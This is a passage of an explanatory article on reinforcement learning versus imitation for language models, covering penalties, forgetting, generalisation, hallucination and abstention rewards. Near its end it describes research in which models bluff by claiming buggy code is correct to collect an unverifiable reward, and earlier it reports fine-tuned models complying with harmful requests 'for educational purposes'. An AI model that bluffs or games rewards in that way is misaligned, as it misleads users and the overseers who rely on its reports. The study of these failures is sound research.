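| Failures only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Successes only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |

On mathematics, models trained only on penalties for failures, or only on successes, achieved most of DAPO's gain. On the puzzles, models learned nothing from penalties alone, while those trained only on successes got more than halfway to DAPO's score. Wu and colleagues conclude that penalties alone work only if the model already has a high pass@k on the task.

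Sampling noise offers an explanation. The two halves have the same average gradient, but successes-only training makes an update in a fraction p of answers, and failures-only training in the other 1 − p. If right and wrong answers have gradients of similar size, the variance of the failures-only estimate is about

(1 − p) / p

times that of the successes-only estimate. At a success rate of 1.5%, this is a factor of 66, so the few right answers are far more informative than the many wrong ones. At 90%, failures-only training has a ninth of the variance. The formula also fits Llama's results on mathematics. Wu and colleagues class this as an unfamiliar task, yet penalties alone worked slightly better than successes alone. Llama already solved about a third of the problems, so the penalties had only about twice the variance.

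Noise can also make identical runs end differently. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports repeated runs with the same settings in which penalties dominated. One run remained fairly stable, and another collapsed after about 78 steps. In a wider set of experiments on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* that collapse consistently came with a sharp rise in entropy. High entropy is therefore useful only while the model's alternatives are still plausible. On the logic puzzles, penalties also kept entropy up, but accuracy didn't improve.

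### Problems with no right answers

Penalties work worst on problems where every sampled answer is wrong. GRPO skips these problems because all the advantages are zero, but plain REINFORCE with a reward of −1 penalises every answer. Xiong and colleagues tried removing different kinds of problem when training the LLaMA model with REINFORCE. Removing those with only wrong answers helped most, while removing those with only right answers helped little. They attribute most of GRPO's better performance over REINFORCE to skipping the problems with only wrong answers.

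Some of these failures may still be informative. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly on the same 1,024 problems and examined those it failed at first but later solved. Before the first success, its wrong answers to these problems had higher entropy near the beginning than its wrong answers to problems that remained unsolved. On these problems, the model had apparently not yet settled on one approach.

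NAPO uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains a right answer. When it doesn't, NAPO ranks the wrong answers by the share of their uncertainty that falls in the first fifth of the answer, and penalises those with a larger share more strongly. The rationale is that a penalty can redirect the model more easily where it still has plausible alternatives. Pass@256 rose by 10.0 points on the 2024 AIME and 6.6 points on the 2025 AIME, or about three and two problems respectively. Penalising every failure equally may therefore be harmful even where selective penalties help.

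### How reliable the checker must be

Suppose a checker rejects a fraction f of right answers and accepts a fraction a of wrong ones, at random. The probability that it accepts an answer is then p(1 − f) + (1 − p)a, and the gradient of this is

(1 − f − a) × ∇p

Random errors therefore weaken the average signal in both halves without changing its direction. If f is 0.1 and a is 0.05, the signal keeps 85% of its strength. Systematic errors are worse because a checker that rejects every correct answer written in an unusual format, for example, trains the model to avoid that format.

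With a perfect checker, failures-only training stops once the model always answers correctly. If the checker rejects a random 5% of right answers, training continues past that point, but the penalties only add noise.

Wu and colleagues also trained models with random rewards, for which f + a = 1 and the formula predicts no signal. On the logic puzzles, Qwen's accuracy reached only 10.2, compared with 42.6 for correct rewards, and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 45.2 to 32.7. On MATH500, however, random rewards raised accuracy from 40.8 to 57.5, so some of the improvement that Qwen models show in mathematics evidently doesn't depend on which answers the training rewards or penalises. Failures-only training with a real checker reached 68.7 in the same experiments, a gain of about 28 points, of which about 11 were beyond the gain from random rewards.

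## Whether penalties or self-generated data separate reinforcement from imitation

The successes-only and failures-only runs all trained a model on its own answers. Ordinary imitation uses text from people or other models and has no penalties, so either difference could explain why reinforcement learning gives different results. To separate the two effects, researchers need to train some models on their own answers without penalties and others on outside answers with penalties.

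### A learner who can ask

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, uses learning theory to argue that negative feedback is powerful. A learner that imitates sees only what the demonstrator shows it. A careless or hostile demonstrator can leave out the examples that would rule out a wrong hypothesis, and the learner can't notice the gap. A learner that can propose an answer and ask whether it is right is in a stronger position, because a truthful teacher has to reveal a mistake when asked about it.

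Suppose every demonstration of division has a whole-number result, such as 12 / 4 = 3. The rule "divide and drop the remainder" fits these examples as well as true division does, and more examples of the same kind would not help. If the learner answers 3 to 7 / 2, telling it once that the answer is wrong rules out that rule.

Goldberg's argument combines self-generated data with negative feedback, since the learner chooses what to ask and the teacher can say no. But it doesn't require negative advantages. If training discards wrong answers and reinforces right ones, the answer 3 gets no reinforcement, while 3.5 gets some whenever the model writes it, so the checker's rejections still affect what the model learns. The argument therefore supports checking a model's own answers more than it supports penalizing the wrong ones.

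The argument also depends on the prompts. If no training problem has a remainder, the model never gives the answer that would expose its error.

Goldberg was less convinced by the complaint that imitation punishes harmless rewordings, since imitation works well in practice. He gave more weight to an argument about facts the model doesn't know.

### When online training should not help

In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons. The model's score for a new answer adds no information about people's preferences beyond what was in those comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) therefore ask why it helps to train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning, when developers could train the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does.

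Under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum, both routes provably lead to the same policy, so there is no gain.

Another of their theorems covers SPIN, which treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer to the same prompt as the rejected one. In a simplified version with a linear loss, the average update is exactly that of ordinary imitation. The gradients of a model's own answers average to zero, so penalising all of them equally adds only noise, and a penalty helps only if it depends on how good each answer is.

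In practice, online and offline training gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise posts both ways, using the DPO loss each time. The offline models learned from human comparisons. For the online models, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and used the best and worst as a pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online models' win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less of the data. DPO pushes down rejected answers in both cases, so the presence of penalties can't explain the gap.

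The amount of self-generated data doesn't explain it well either. Nearly tripling the online data by adding prompts barely improved the results.

Their preferred explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. You can judge a path through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one, you have to choose the right direction at every junction. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best under some simple rule. Direct training on the comparisons has to search among all policies. Consistent with this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

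The explanation predicts that online training won't help when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, where online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. They also tested it with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many of its words appear, in order, in a human-written reference. To predict this score, a reward model would have to learn the references, and a model that had learned them could copy them. Online training gave no improvement on ROUGE-L.

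These results fit the theory but don't prove it. A reward model that had learned ROUGE-L badly would have produced the same results, and two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement.

The theory also explains less about training with a real checker. Running tests on a new program produces a fact that was not in any earlier data, so the learner in Goldberg's argument does learn something new.

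### Four combinations of data and penalties

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared all four combinations directly. It measured forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities while a model learns a new task, as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to answer chemistry questions.

| Source of answers | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
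| Other models | Imitation | SimPO |

SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. In this experiment its loss was

loss = −log σ(log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer) − 1)

The researchers first tried raising the likelihood of right answers and lowering the likelihood of wrong ones, but this was unstable, as one would expect from a penalty with no lower bound.

A model that learns more may also forget more, so the researchers trained many models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate. They then compared each method's best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and average accuracy on six older benchmarks, covering areas such as common sense, knowledge, instruction following and programming.

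REINFORCE without penalties had about the same trade-off between accuracy and forgetting as GRPO, and SimPO had about the same trade-off as imitation. REINFORCE and GRPO, which used the model's own answers, forgot less and reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the original model. On this evidence, low forgetting comes from self-generated data, not penalties.

The comparison between REINFORCE and GRPO is the cleaner test of penalties, and its result is consistent with the previous section's theory that reinforcing successes and penalising failures have the same average gradient. SimPO is a weaker test because its loss has a different shape from GRPO's and it penalises another model's mistakes, which the model being trained might never have made. The experiment covers only one task and one small model, and the results are curves without exact values.

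The difference in forgetting between reinforcement and imitation also appeared on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model on mathematics and on using software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. GRPO, with no KL penalty, left the language model's older abilities nearly unchanged. With imitation, even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp loss of older abilities. This trade-off was much the same in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

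### Why a model's own answers change it less

A smaller experiment shows a possible reason. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In both stages, any answer with the same parity as the pictured digit counted as correct. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

Suppose the picture shows a 4, any even digit counts as right, and the network gives a probability of 0.30 to "4", 0.20 to "8", 0.10 to "0" and 0.40 to the odd digits together. If we keep only the network's own right answers, the probabilities of "4", "8" and "0" become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Each has grown by a factor of 1/0.6, so the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is log(1/0.6), or 0.51. No other distribution that gives only right answers has a smaller KL divergence from the original.

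A demonstrator might instead label every even digit "0". This is also always right, but the KL divergence is log(1/0.10), or 2.30. The network has to change much more to reach the same accuracy.

In this experiment, a curve predicting forgetting from the KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation, compared with 34% to 58% for various measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, the KL divergence on the new task explained 71%.

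The researchers then trained the network by imitation on labels drawn from the closest distribution that is always right, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Imitating the answers of a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Neither imitation run used penalties or the network's own current answers. Forgetting seems to depend on how far the training text is from what the model already produces, and training on the model's own right answers is an easy way to keep that distance small.

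Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 ends at whichever always-correct policy is closest to the starting policy. The proof assumes that each update fits the filtered answers almost exactly and that the set of possible policies has a mathematical form that neural networks generally lack.

Ordinary gradient steps tend to raise the probabilities of the likelier right answers by a larger factor than the others, instead of raising them all in proportion. This is because the average push on a right answer's logit is its probability times the chance of a wrong answer. In the example, that is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 for "4", 0.08 for "8" and 0.04 for "0". The theorem is therefore best read as describing a tendency.

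### Why the answers have to be fresh

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with more models in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of three tasks: IFEval, which tests following precise instructions; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, in percentage points. The drop is the average fall on the other tasks, which also included mathematics and safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

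| Model and method | IFEval: gain / drop | MMLU: gain / drop | Countdown: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, imitation | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, imitation | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
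| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The imitation runs used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. REINFORCE used the raw reward of 0 or 1, so wrong answers got no negative reward, yet models trained with it forgot far less than those trained by imitation in all six comparisons. On IFEval they forgot somewhat more than models trained with GRPO, so penalties, or another part of GRPO's advantage calculation, may give a little extra protection. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference except for the Llama models on IFEval.

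Imitation also worsened performance in ordinary conversation. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a chat benchmark. Imitation on MMLU cut this to 11.6%, and imitation on Countdown cut it to zero. After GRPO on any of the three tasks, the win rate was between 41% and 43%.

Chen and colleagues then tested how closely the data has to follow the current model. They sampled answers once from the initial model and trained on the correct ones, which still caused severe forgetting. After training on MMLU this way, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it imitated the larger model and 0.3 with GRPO.

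When the Qwen models instead sampled new answers at the start of each pass over the data, they matched or beat ordinary imitation on the trained task with little or no forgetting. This method still imitates right answers and uses no penalties. The answers evidently have to come from a fairly recent version of the model, but it need not be the current one.

The identity behind baselines suggests why old answers do harm. If the model already solves a problem every time, the updates from reinforcing fresh answers average to zero. But updates that keep reinforcing the same stored answers continue until the model reproduces their wording, even though other wordings were just as good.

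KL divergence is only a rough predictor of forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across Chen and colleagues' runs. In the MMLU example, the smaller Llama model forgot more after training on its own stored answers than after imitating the larger model, even though its KL divergence was lower (39 compared with 48).

A simulation gives another reason for caution. Imitation minimises the KL divergence of the target from the model, which heavily penalises the model for missing anything in the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises the model for writing things the target would rarely produce. A common intuition is that the second objective should cause more forgetting, because it penalises the model little for abandoning old behaviour.

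Chen and colleagues represented the model as bell curves on a line, with one region for old knowledge and another for the new task. With one curve, reinforcement learning caused more forgetting than imitation, losing 0.70 of the overlap with the old region compared with 0.64. With two curves, reinforcement learning moved one to the new task and left the other almost in place, while imitation lost 0.12 of the old overlap. A language model with many separate abilities is probably closer to the two-curve case. But even with two curves, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

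### Does imitation only memorise?

A model can keep its old abilities and still fail to apply what it learned to new kinds of problem. A 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues popularised the view that models memorise when trained by imitation but generalise when trained by reinforcement learning. Their evidence came from synthetic tasks, and later work reported a similar pattern for models trained on mathematics.

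Ren, Wang and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026) that many of these comparisons had used poor data, short training or weak models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with the right final answer. After one pass over the data, they found the expected weak transfer to other subjects. Over eight passes, performance on several other benchmarks fell at first, then recovered and rose above the starting level.

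They also varied the demonstrations. The first three datasets below contain the same problems, and all the datasets are about the same size. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Demonstrations | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
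| Mathematics, final solution only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on the human solutions, which some earlier studies had used, made the model worse at everything in the table. Training on long reasoning about mathematics improved its scores in programming and science. Even reasoning about a number game helped, which is hard to explain if the model only memorised its demonstrations. Model size also mattered, since a version with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on the same data.

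Ren and colleagues started from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so their results are more about gaining new abilities than losing old ones. They also compared imitation with GRPO, using the same starting model, problems, batch size, maximum answer length and number of updates. Imitation did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. But they didn't match the total computation, and the imitating model learned from a larger model that could already reason at length, while the GRPO model learned only from its own scored attempts.

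Some of the transfer was unwanted. After training on long mathematical reasoning, the models complied with harmful requests much more often. In 67.3% of responses to such requests, the model justified complying with phrases like "for educational purposes", compared with 6.3% for the base model.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for the amount of data. Comparisons often use the same problems for both methods, but GRPO might train on eight answers to each problem while imitation trains on one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and averaged its scores on twelve benchmarks in other areas. The base model scored 33.8, and GRPO raised this to 43.8.

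| Source of the demonstrations | One right answer per problem | As many answers as GRPO used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The model after GRPO | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

With equal numbers of answers, imitation matched GRPO. The larger datasets contained about 39,600 right answers and 98,600 wrong ones, and the model learned to imitate them all. Reinforcement learning would normally penalise the wrong answers, which made up about 71% of the total, but the model still generalised as well as GRPO. Adding the wrong answers improved transfer compared with using the right ones alone, possibly because they contained many correct steps.

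This doesn't show that demonstrations can replace reinforcement learning, because the best ones came mostly from a model already trained with GRPO, and imitation passed on the results of that training. Training on the same number of answers from the stronger outside model gave only 36.7. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the pattern was similar but the differences were smaller. GRPO gave 42.5, the best mixture gave 42.6 and answers from the outside model gave 39.7.

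The averages also depend heavily on two related benchmarks. The model trained on one answer per problem from the stronger model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. It was probably failing to state its answers in the expected form. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of the difference between this model and the GRPO model. On the other ten benchmarks, this model averaged 41.7 and the GRPO model 44.7, so formatting may explain some of the apparently poor generalisation.

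The two papers report opposite results on repetition. With the number of updates fixed, Ren and colleagues' model scored 59.9 on GPQA after eight passes over 2,500 examples and 46.8 after one pass over 20,000. Hou and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set was worse than using more distinct answers for the same computation. They attribute the benefit of larger sets to rare solution methods that small ones leave out, which recalls Goldberg's careless demonstrator. Repetition may help more when the demonstrations are long and unlike anything the student would write.

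### Accuracy and diversity

The evidence that self-generated data matters is strongest for forgetting. Accuracy on the new task can depend on something else. On Countdown, the larger Llama model gained 60.4 points with GRPO and 7.5 with REINFORCE, though both methods trained it on its own answers and neither caused forgetting. GRPO's advantage calculation introduces penalties, but it also changes how much weight each problem gets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalties. Xiong and colleagues' RAFT++, which has no penalties, nearly matched GRPO, so high accuracy doesn't always require them.

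By contrast, self-generated data alone evidently doesn't preserve diversity, and penalties can help. Zhu and colleagues used the model's own answers in both kinds of run, but training on successes alone reduced diversity, while training on failures alone largely preserved it. The experiments on forgetting would not have detected this difference, because they measured average accuracy and not whether a model could still find a right answer in many attempts.

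In the 2026 results, generalisation required neither penalties nor training on the model's own current answers. Imitation generalised well when the demonstrations were good, the model was capable enough and training lasted long enough. Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage because it can produce suitable demonstrations when none exist yet.

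## Penalties for wrong answers and learning to say "I don't know"

Correct demonstrations can still teach a language model to guess. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of the PPO paper, explained how in an April 2023 talk. In an example that The Decoder reported, a fine-tuning dataset asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the demonstrator answers "Solo". If the model's weights already store this fact from pretraining, the example trains it to answer from stored information. If they don't, the example trains it to name a film without the information needed to pick the right one.

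Conversely, a demonstrator who writes "I don't know" about a fact that the model stores teaches it to withhold answers. Demonstrators can't reliably avoid either mistake, because they can't see which facts a model stores. Imitating a stronger model has the same drawback. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, that is, state made-up facts as if they were true.

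Goldberg limited the argument to questions that depend on stored knowledge, not tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story. If the model only memorises an unfamiliar question and its answer, this does little harm, but it also doesn't help much because users will ask other questions. If the model instead generalises from the example, it learns to make things up.

Scoring the model's own answers avoids this, since nobody has to find out in advance which facts the model has stored. Invented answers are usually wrong, so over many samples they get less reward than answers based on stored facts. If abstaining also gets more reward than a wrong answer, the model can learn to abstain where it would otherwise invent an answer.

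Goldberg concluded that training for truthful answers has to use reinforcement learning. Schulman gave imitation a larger role, arguing that demonstrations can teach a model how to express doubt or admit an error, and reinforcement learning then teaches it when to do so. A model that never writes "I don't know" can't earn a reward for it, so Goldberg also suggested starting with some demonstrations of abstaining.

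### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the premise with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They first measured how familiar each question was to the pretrained model. For TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, they sampled 12 answers per question and counted the wrong ones.

When a question is familiar, training can build on associations that the network already has. When it isn't, Kang and colleagues suggested, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to learn a single blind guess for all such questions:

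blind guess = the distribution over answers with the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples

In imitation training, this is the mix of answers that the demonstrators gave to those examples. The hypothesis predicts that the model will default to the same mix on new unfamiliar questions.

A test with MMLU's multiple-choice questions supports this. In the training data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new questions, the model's predictions approached 50% B and 50% C as the questions became less familiar.

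Three models trained on TriviaQA differed only in their "I don't know" labels. The first, trained on the true answer to every question, gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The second, trained with "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. The third, trained with the same number of these labels placed at random, also abstained, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

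This supports Schulman's premise but not Goldberg's conclusion that reinforcement learning is necessary. Imitation can teach a model to abstain when it should if the labels match what the model knows. But to write those labels, Kang and colleagues had to sample the model's answers and check them, which is also how reinforcement learning gets its information.

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically teach abstention either. Kang and colleagues trained models with PPO, giving +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, but increasingly abstained when it earned 0. With four options, a random guess earns 2 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.75 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

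Imitation also increased hallucination in a newer model. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the reference answers to factual questions. Across four benchmarks, the share of wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and the model stopped abstaining. The share of right answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%, so the extra errors didn't come only from attempting more questions. The demonstrations contained only the reference answers, so some of that drop may have happened because the model lost the habit of reasoning first.

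The effect of fine-tuning on new information can depend on how long training lasts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which such fine-tuning reduced hallucination at first and increased it later.

### Objections to the argument

One commenter on Goldberg's essay thought the argument worked only if fine-tuning changed the last few layers and left the stored facts unchanged, because training that updates every weight can add the missing fact, as pretraining does. Another commenter agreed that "Solo" would become more likely the next time someone asked about the film, which is what we want.

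An update that makes "Solo" more likely can both store the fact and make the model more inclined to name a film instead of saying "I don't know". The stored fact helps with one question, but the inclination affects many others. In the MMLU experiment, the preference for B and C carried over to questions the model had never trained on. So the objection holds for facts in the training data, but the problem remains for facts outside it.

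A commenter raised a different objection, based on a figure in the InstructGPT paper, which Schulman had co-authored. In that figure, the imitation-trained models hallucinated less than both the base models and the models trained further with PPO. This result seems to contradict the argument, even though it comes from the project the argument was supposed to explain.

The commenter read the figure correctly, but it shows hallucinations on closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the prompt in 21% of these answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Goldberg had excluded such tasks, so the figure doesn't show what happens when a model lacks a fact. The figure is still evidence against the broader claim that RLHF always reduces hallucination compared with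 imitation.

Someone else replied that the figure averages over model sizes. They read the appendix as showing that imitation did better only at 175 billion parameters, and that its lead was small compared with the gains on other measures from PPO-ptx, a version of PPO that mixes in some pretraining text. But those measures, such as following the user's constraints, don't cover whether an answer is true. An advantage found only in the largest model is also hard to dismiss, since most people would want to use that model.

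RLHF can fail to discourage made-up facts because its reward model learns from what people prefer. Schulman noted that raters may lack the information to check a claim and tend to approve of what sounds right. A reward model that learns to rank answers also gives little indication of how much worse a false answer is than a vague one.

Kang and colleagues showed that a reward model's training data affects how it scores unfamiliar claims. They trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and film or book plots, with a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers scored unfamiliar claims too high. One trained on Llama's own answers scored them lower, because Llama's claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false.

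| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, reward model trained on Llama's answers | 64% | 80% |

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. A model that is right with probability p earns

p − c × (1 − p)

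on average by answering. This is more than 0 when

p > c / (1 + c)

Abstaining is the better choice below this threshold. For a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, the size of the penalty determines what it should do:

| Penalty c | Threshold | Average reward for answering at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | abstain |

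More generally, the threshold is the gap between the rewards for abstaining and for a wrong answer, divided by the gap between the rewards for a right answer and a wrong one. In Kang and colleagues' second PPO run, the threshold was 3/5.

When c is 0, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucination survives the later stages of training. If two models know the same facts but only one guesses when unsure, the one that guesses scores higher on a right-or-wrong test. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else creates the same incentive during training.

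They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the rule above solved for c. They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. If the threshold is stated, one model can do well at every level of caution, whereas if the penalty is hidden, developers have to pick one level for all questions.

The guessing starts before reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model whose probabilities match its training text must get some arbitrary facts wrong. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should be expected to make up at least 20% of birthdays. Reinforcement learning can reduce these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but only if the reward makes abstaining worthwhile.

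### Rewards with three outcomes

Wei and colleagues compared a two-way reward, +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, with a three-way reward that gives 0 for abstaining. Suppose GRPO samples one wrong answer and one "I don't know". The two-way reward gives both −1, so both advantages are zero and the model doesn't learn to prefer either response. The three-way reward gives the wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and the abstention +1.

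They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. A larger language model judged whether each answer was right. These are the average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where I have calculated the abstentions as the remainder:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
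| Imitation, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| GRPO, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-way reward gave the most right answers but eliminated abstention. The three-way reward gave 5.7 points fewer right answers and 42.8 points fewer wrong ones than the two-way reward. The imitation-trained model that learned to say "I don't know" abstained almost as often as the three-way model but was right much less often, so it was worse at choosing when to abstain. To label its training data, Wei and colleagues treated a fact as unknown if none of 256 sampled answers was right.

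They also tried using those labels in the reward, giving +1 when a model abstained on a fact labeled unknown. This reward did slightly worse than the plain three-way reward when the models could use retrieved documents. GRPO evidently didn't require a separate estimate of which facts the model could recall, as one would expect from Goldberg's argument.

A checker that rejects right answers can train the model to abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with exact string matching, which rejects many right answers because of their wording, the model ended up answering only 3.6% of questions, essentially all of them wrongly. If a checker rejects a fraction f of right answers, a model that is right with probability p has an apparent success rate of p × (1 − f). At a penalty of 1, a model that is right 70% of the time does better by abstaining once f exceeds 29%. Random checker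 errors only weaken the training signal if the model must answer, but they can reverse it if the model can also abstain.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining while keeping right answers at +1 and wrong ones at −1. They trained two models with GRPO on medical multiple-choice questions with four options plus "I don't know". The results are percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

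| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, the threshold for answering equals the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so a model never has a reason to abstain, and neither model did. Higher rewards made both models more selective. At a reward of 0, 71% of the answers Granite still gave were right, but abstaining also removed most of its right answers. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

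Before training, Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems, so GRPO had few abstentions to reinforce. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, GRPO produced 66% right answers, 34% wrong ones and no abstentions. Training first on demonstrations in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know" solved this exploration problem. After GRPO with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model abstained on 39% of problems, but it was right on only 35% and wrong on 26%. Compared with GRPO alone, right answers fell by 31 percentage points and wrong answers by only 8. Demonstrations of abstaining can evidently do lasting damage if they are chosen without regard to what the model knows.

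### Rewards for claims that a checker can't confirm

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a similar choice between a certain reward and a risky one in *Honesty Is a Race*. A model reads a Python function and decides whether it is correct. It can answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, and a program then checks that the function fails on that input. It can also answer CORRECT, which tests can't confirm because they can only reveal bugs. The reward is r for a valid counterexample, b for CORRECT and 0 for anything else, so a model can bluff by answering CORRECT on a buggy function and still receive b.

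If a fraction p of the model's counterexamples are valid, an attempt earns pr on average. Attempts should therefore win when

pr / b > 1

The abstention rule is a special case. Adding c to every reward doesn't affect GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. "I don't know" then always earns c, a right answer earns 1 + c and a wrong one earns 0. The condition becomes p(1 + c) / c > 1, or p > c / (1 + c). Abstaining is the option with the certain reward here, so a collapse means that the model outputs "I don't know" even for questions it could answer.

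Most of the experiments used logic puzzles, in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. The model can prove that a statement doesn't follow by listing every statement that does. The researchers rewarded the answer "derivable" without requiring a proof, so that it had the same role as CORRECT. They defined honesty as the share of underivable statements, or buggy programs, on which the model gave the true verdict. They counted a run as collapsed if honesty was 20% or less at the end.

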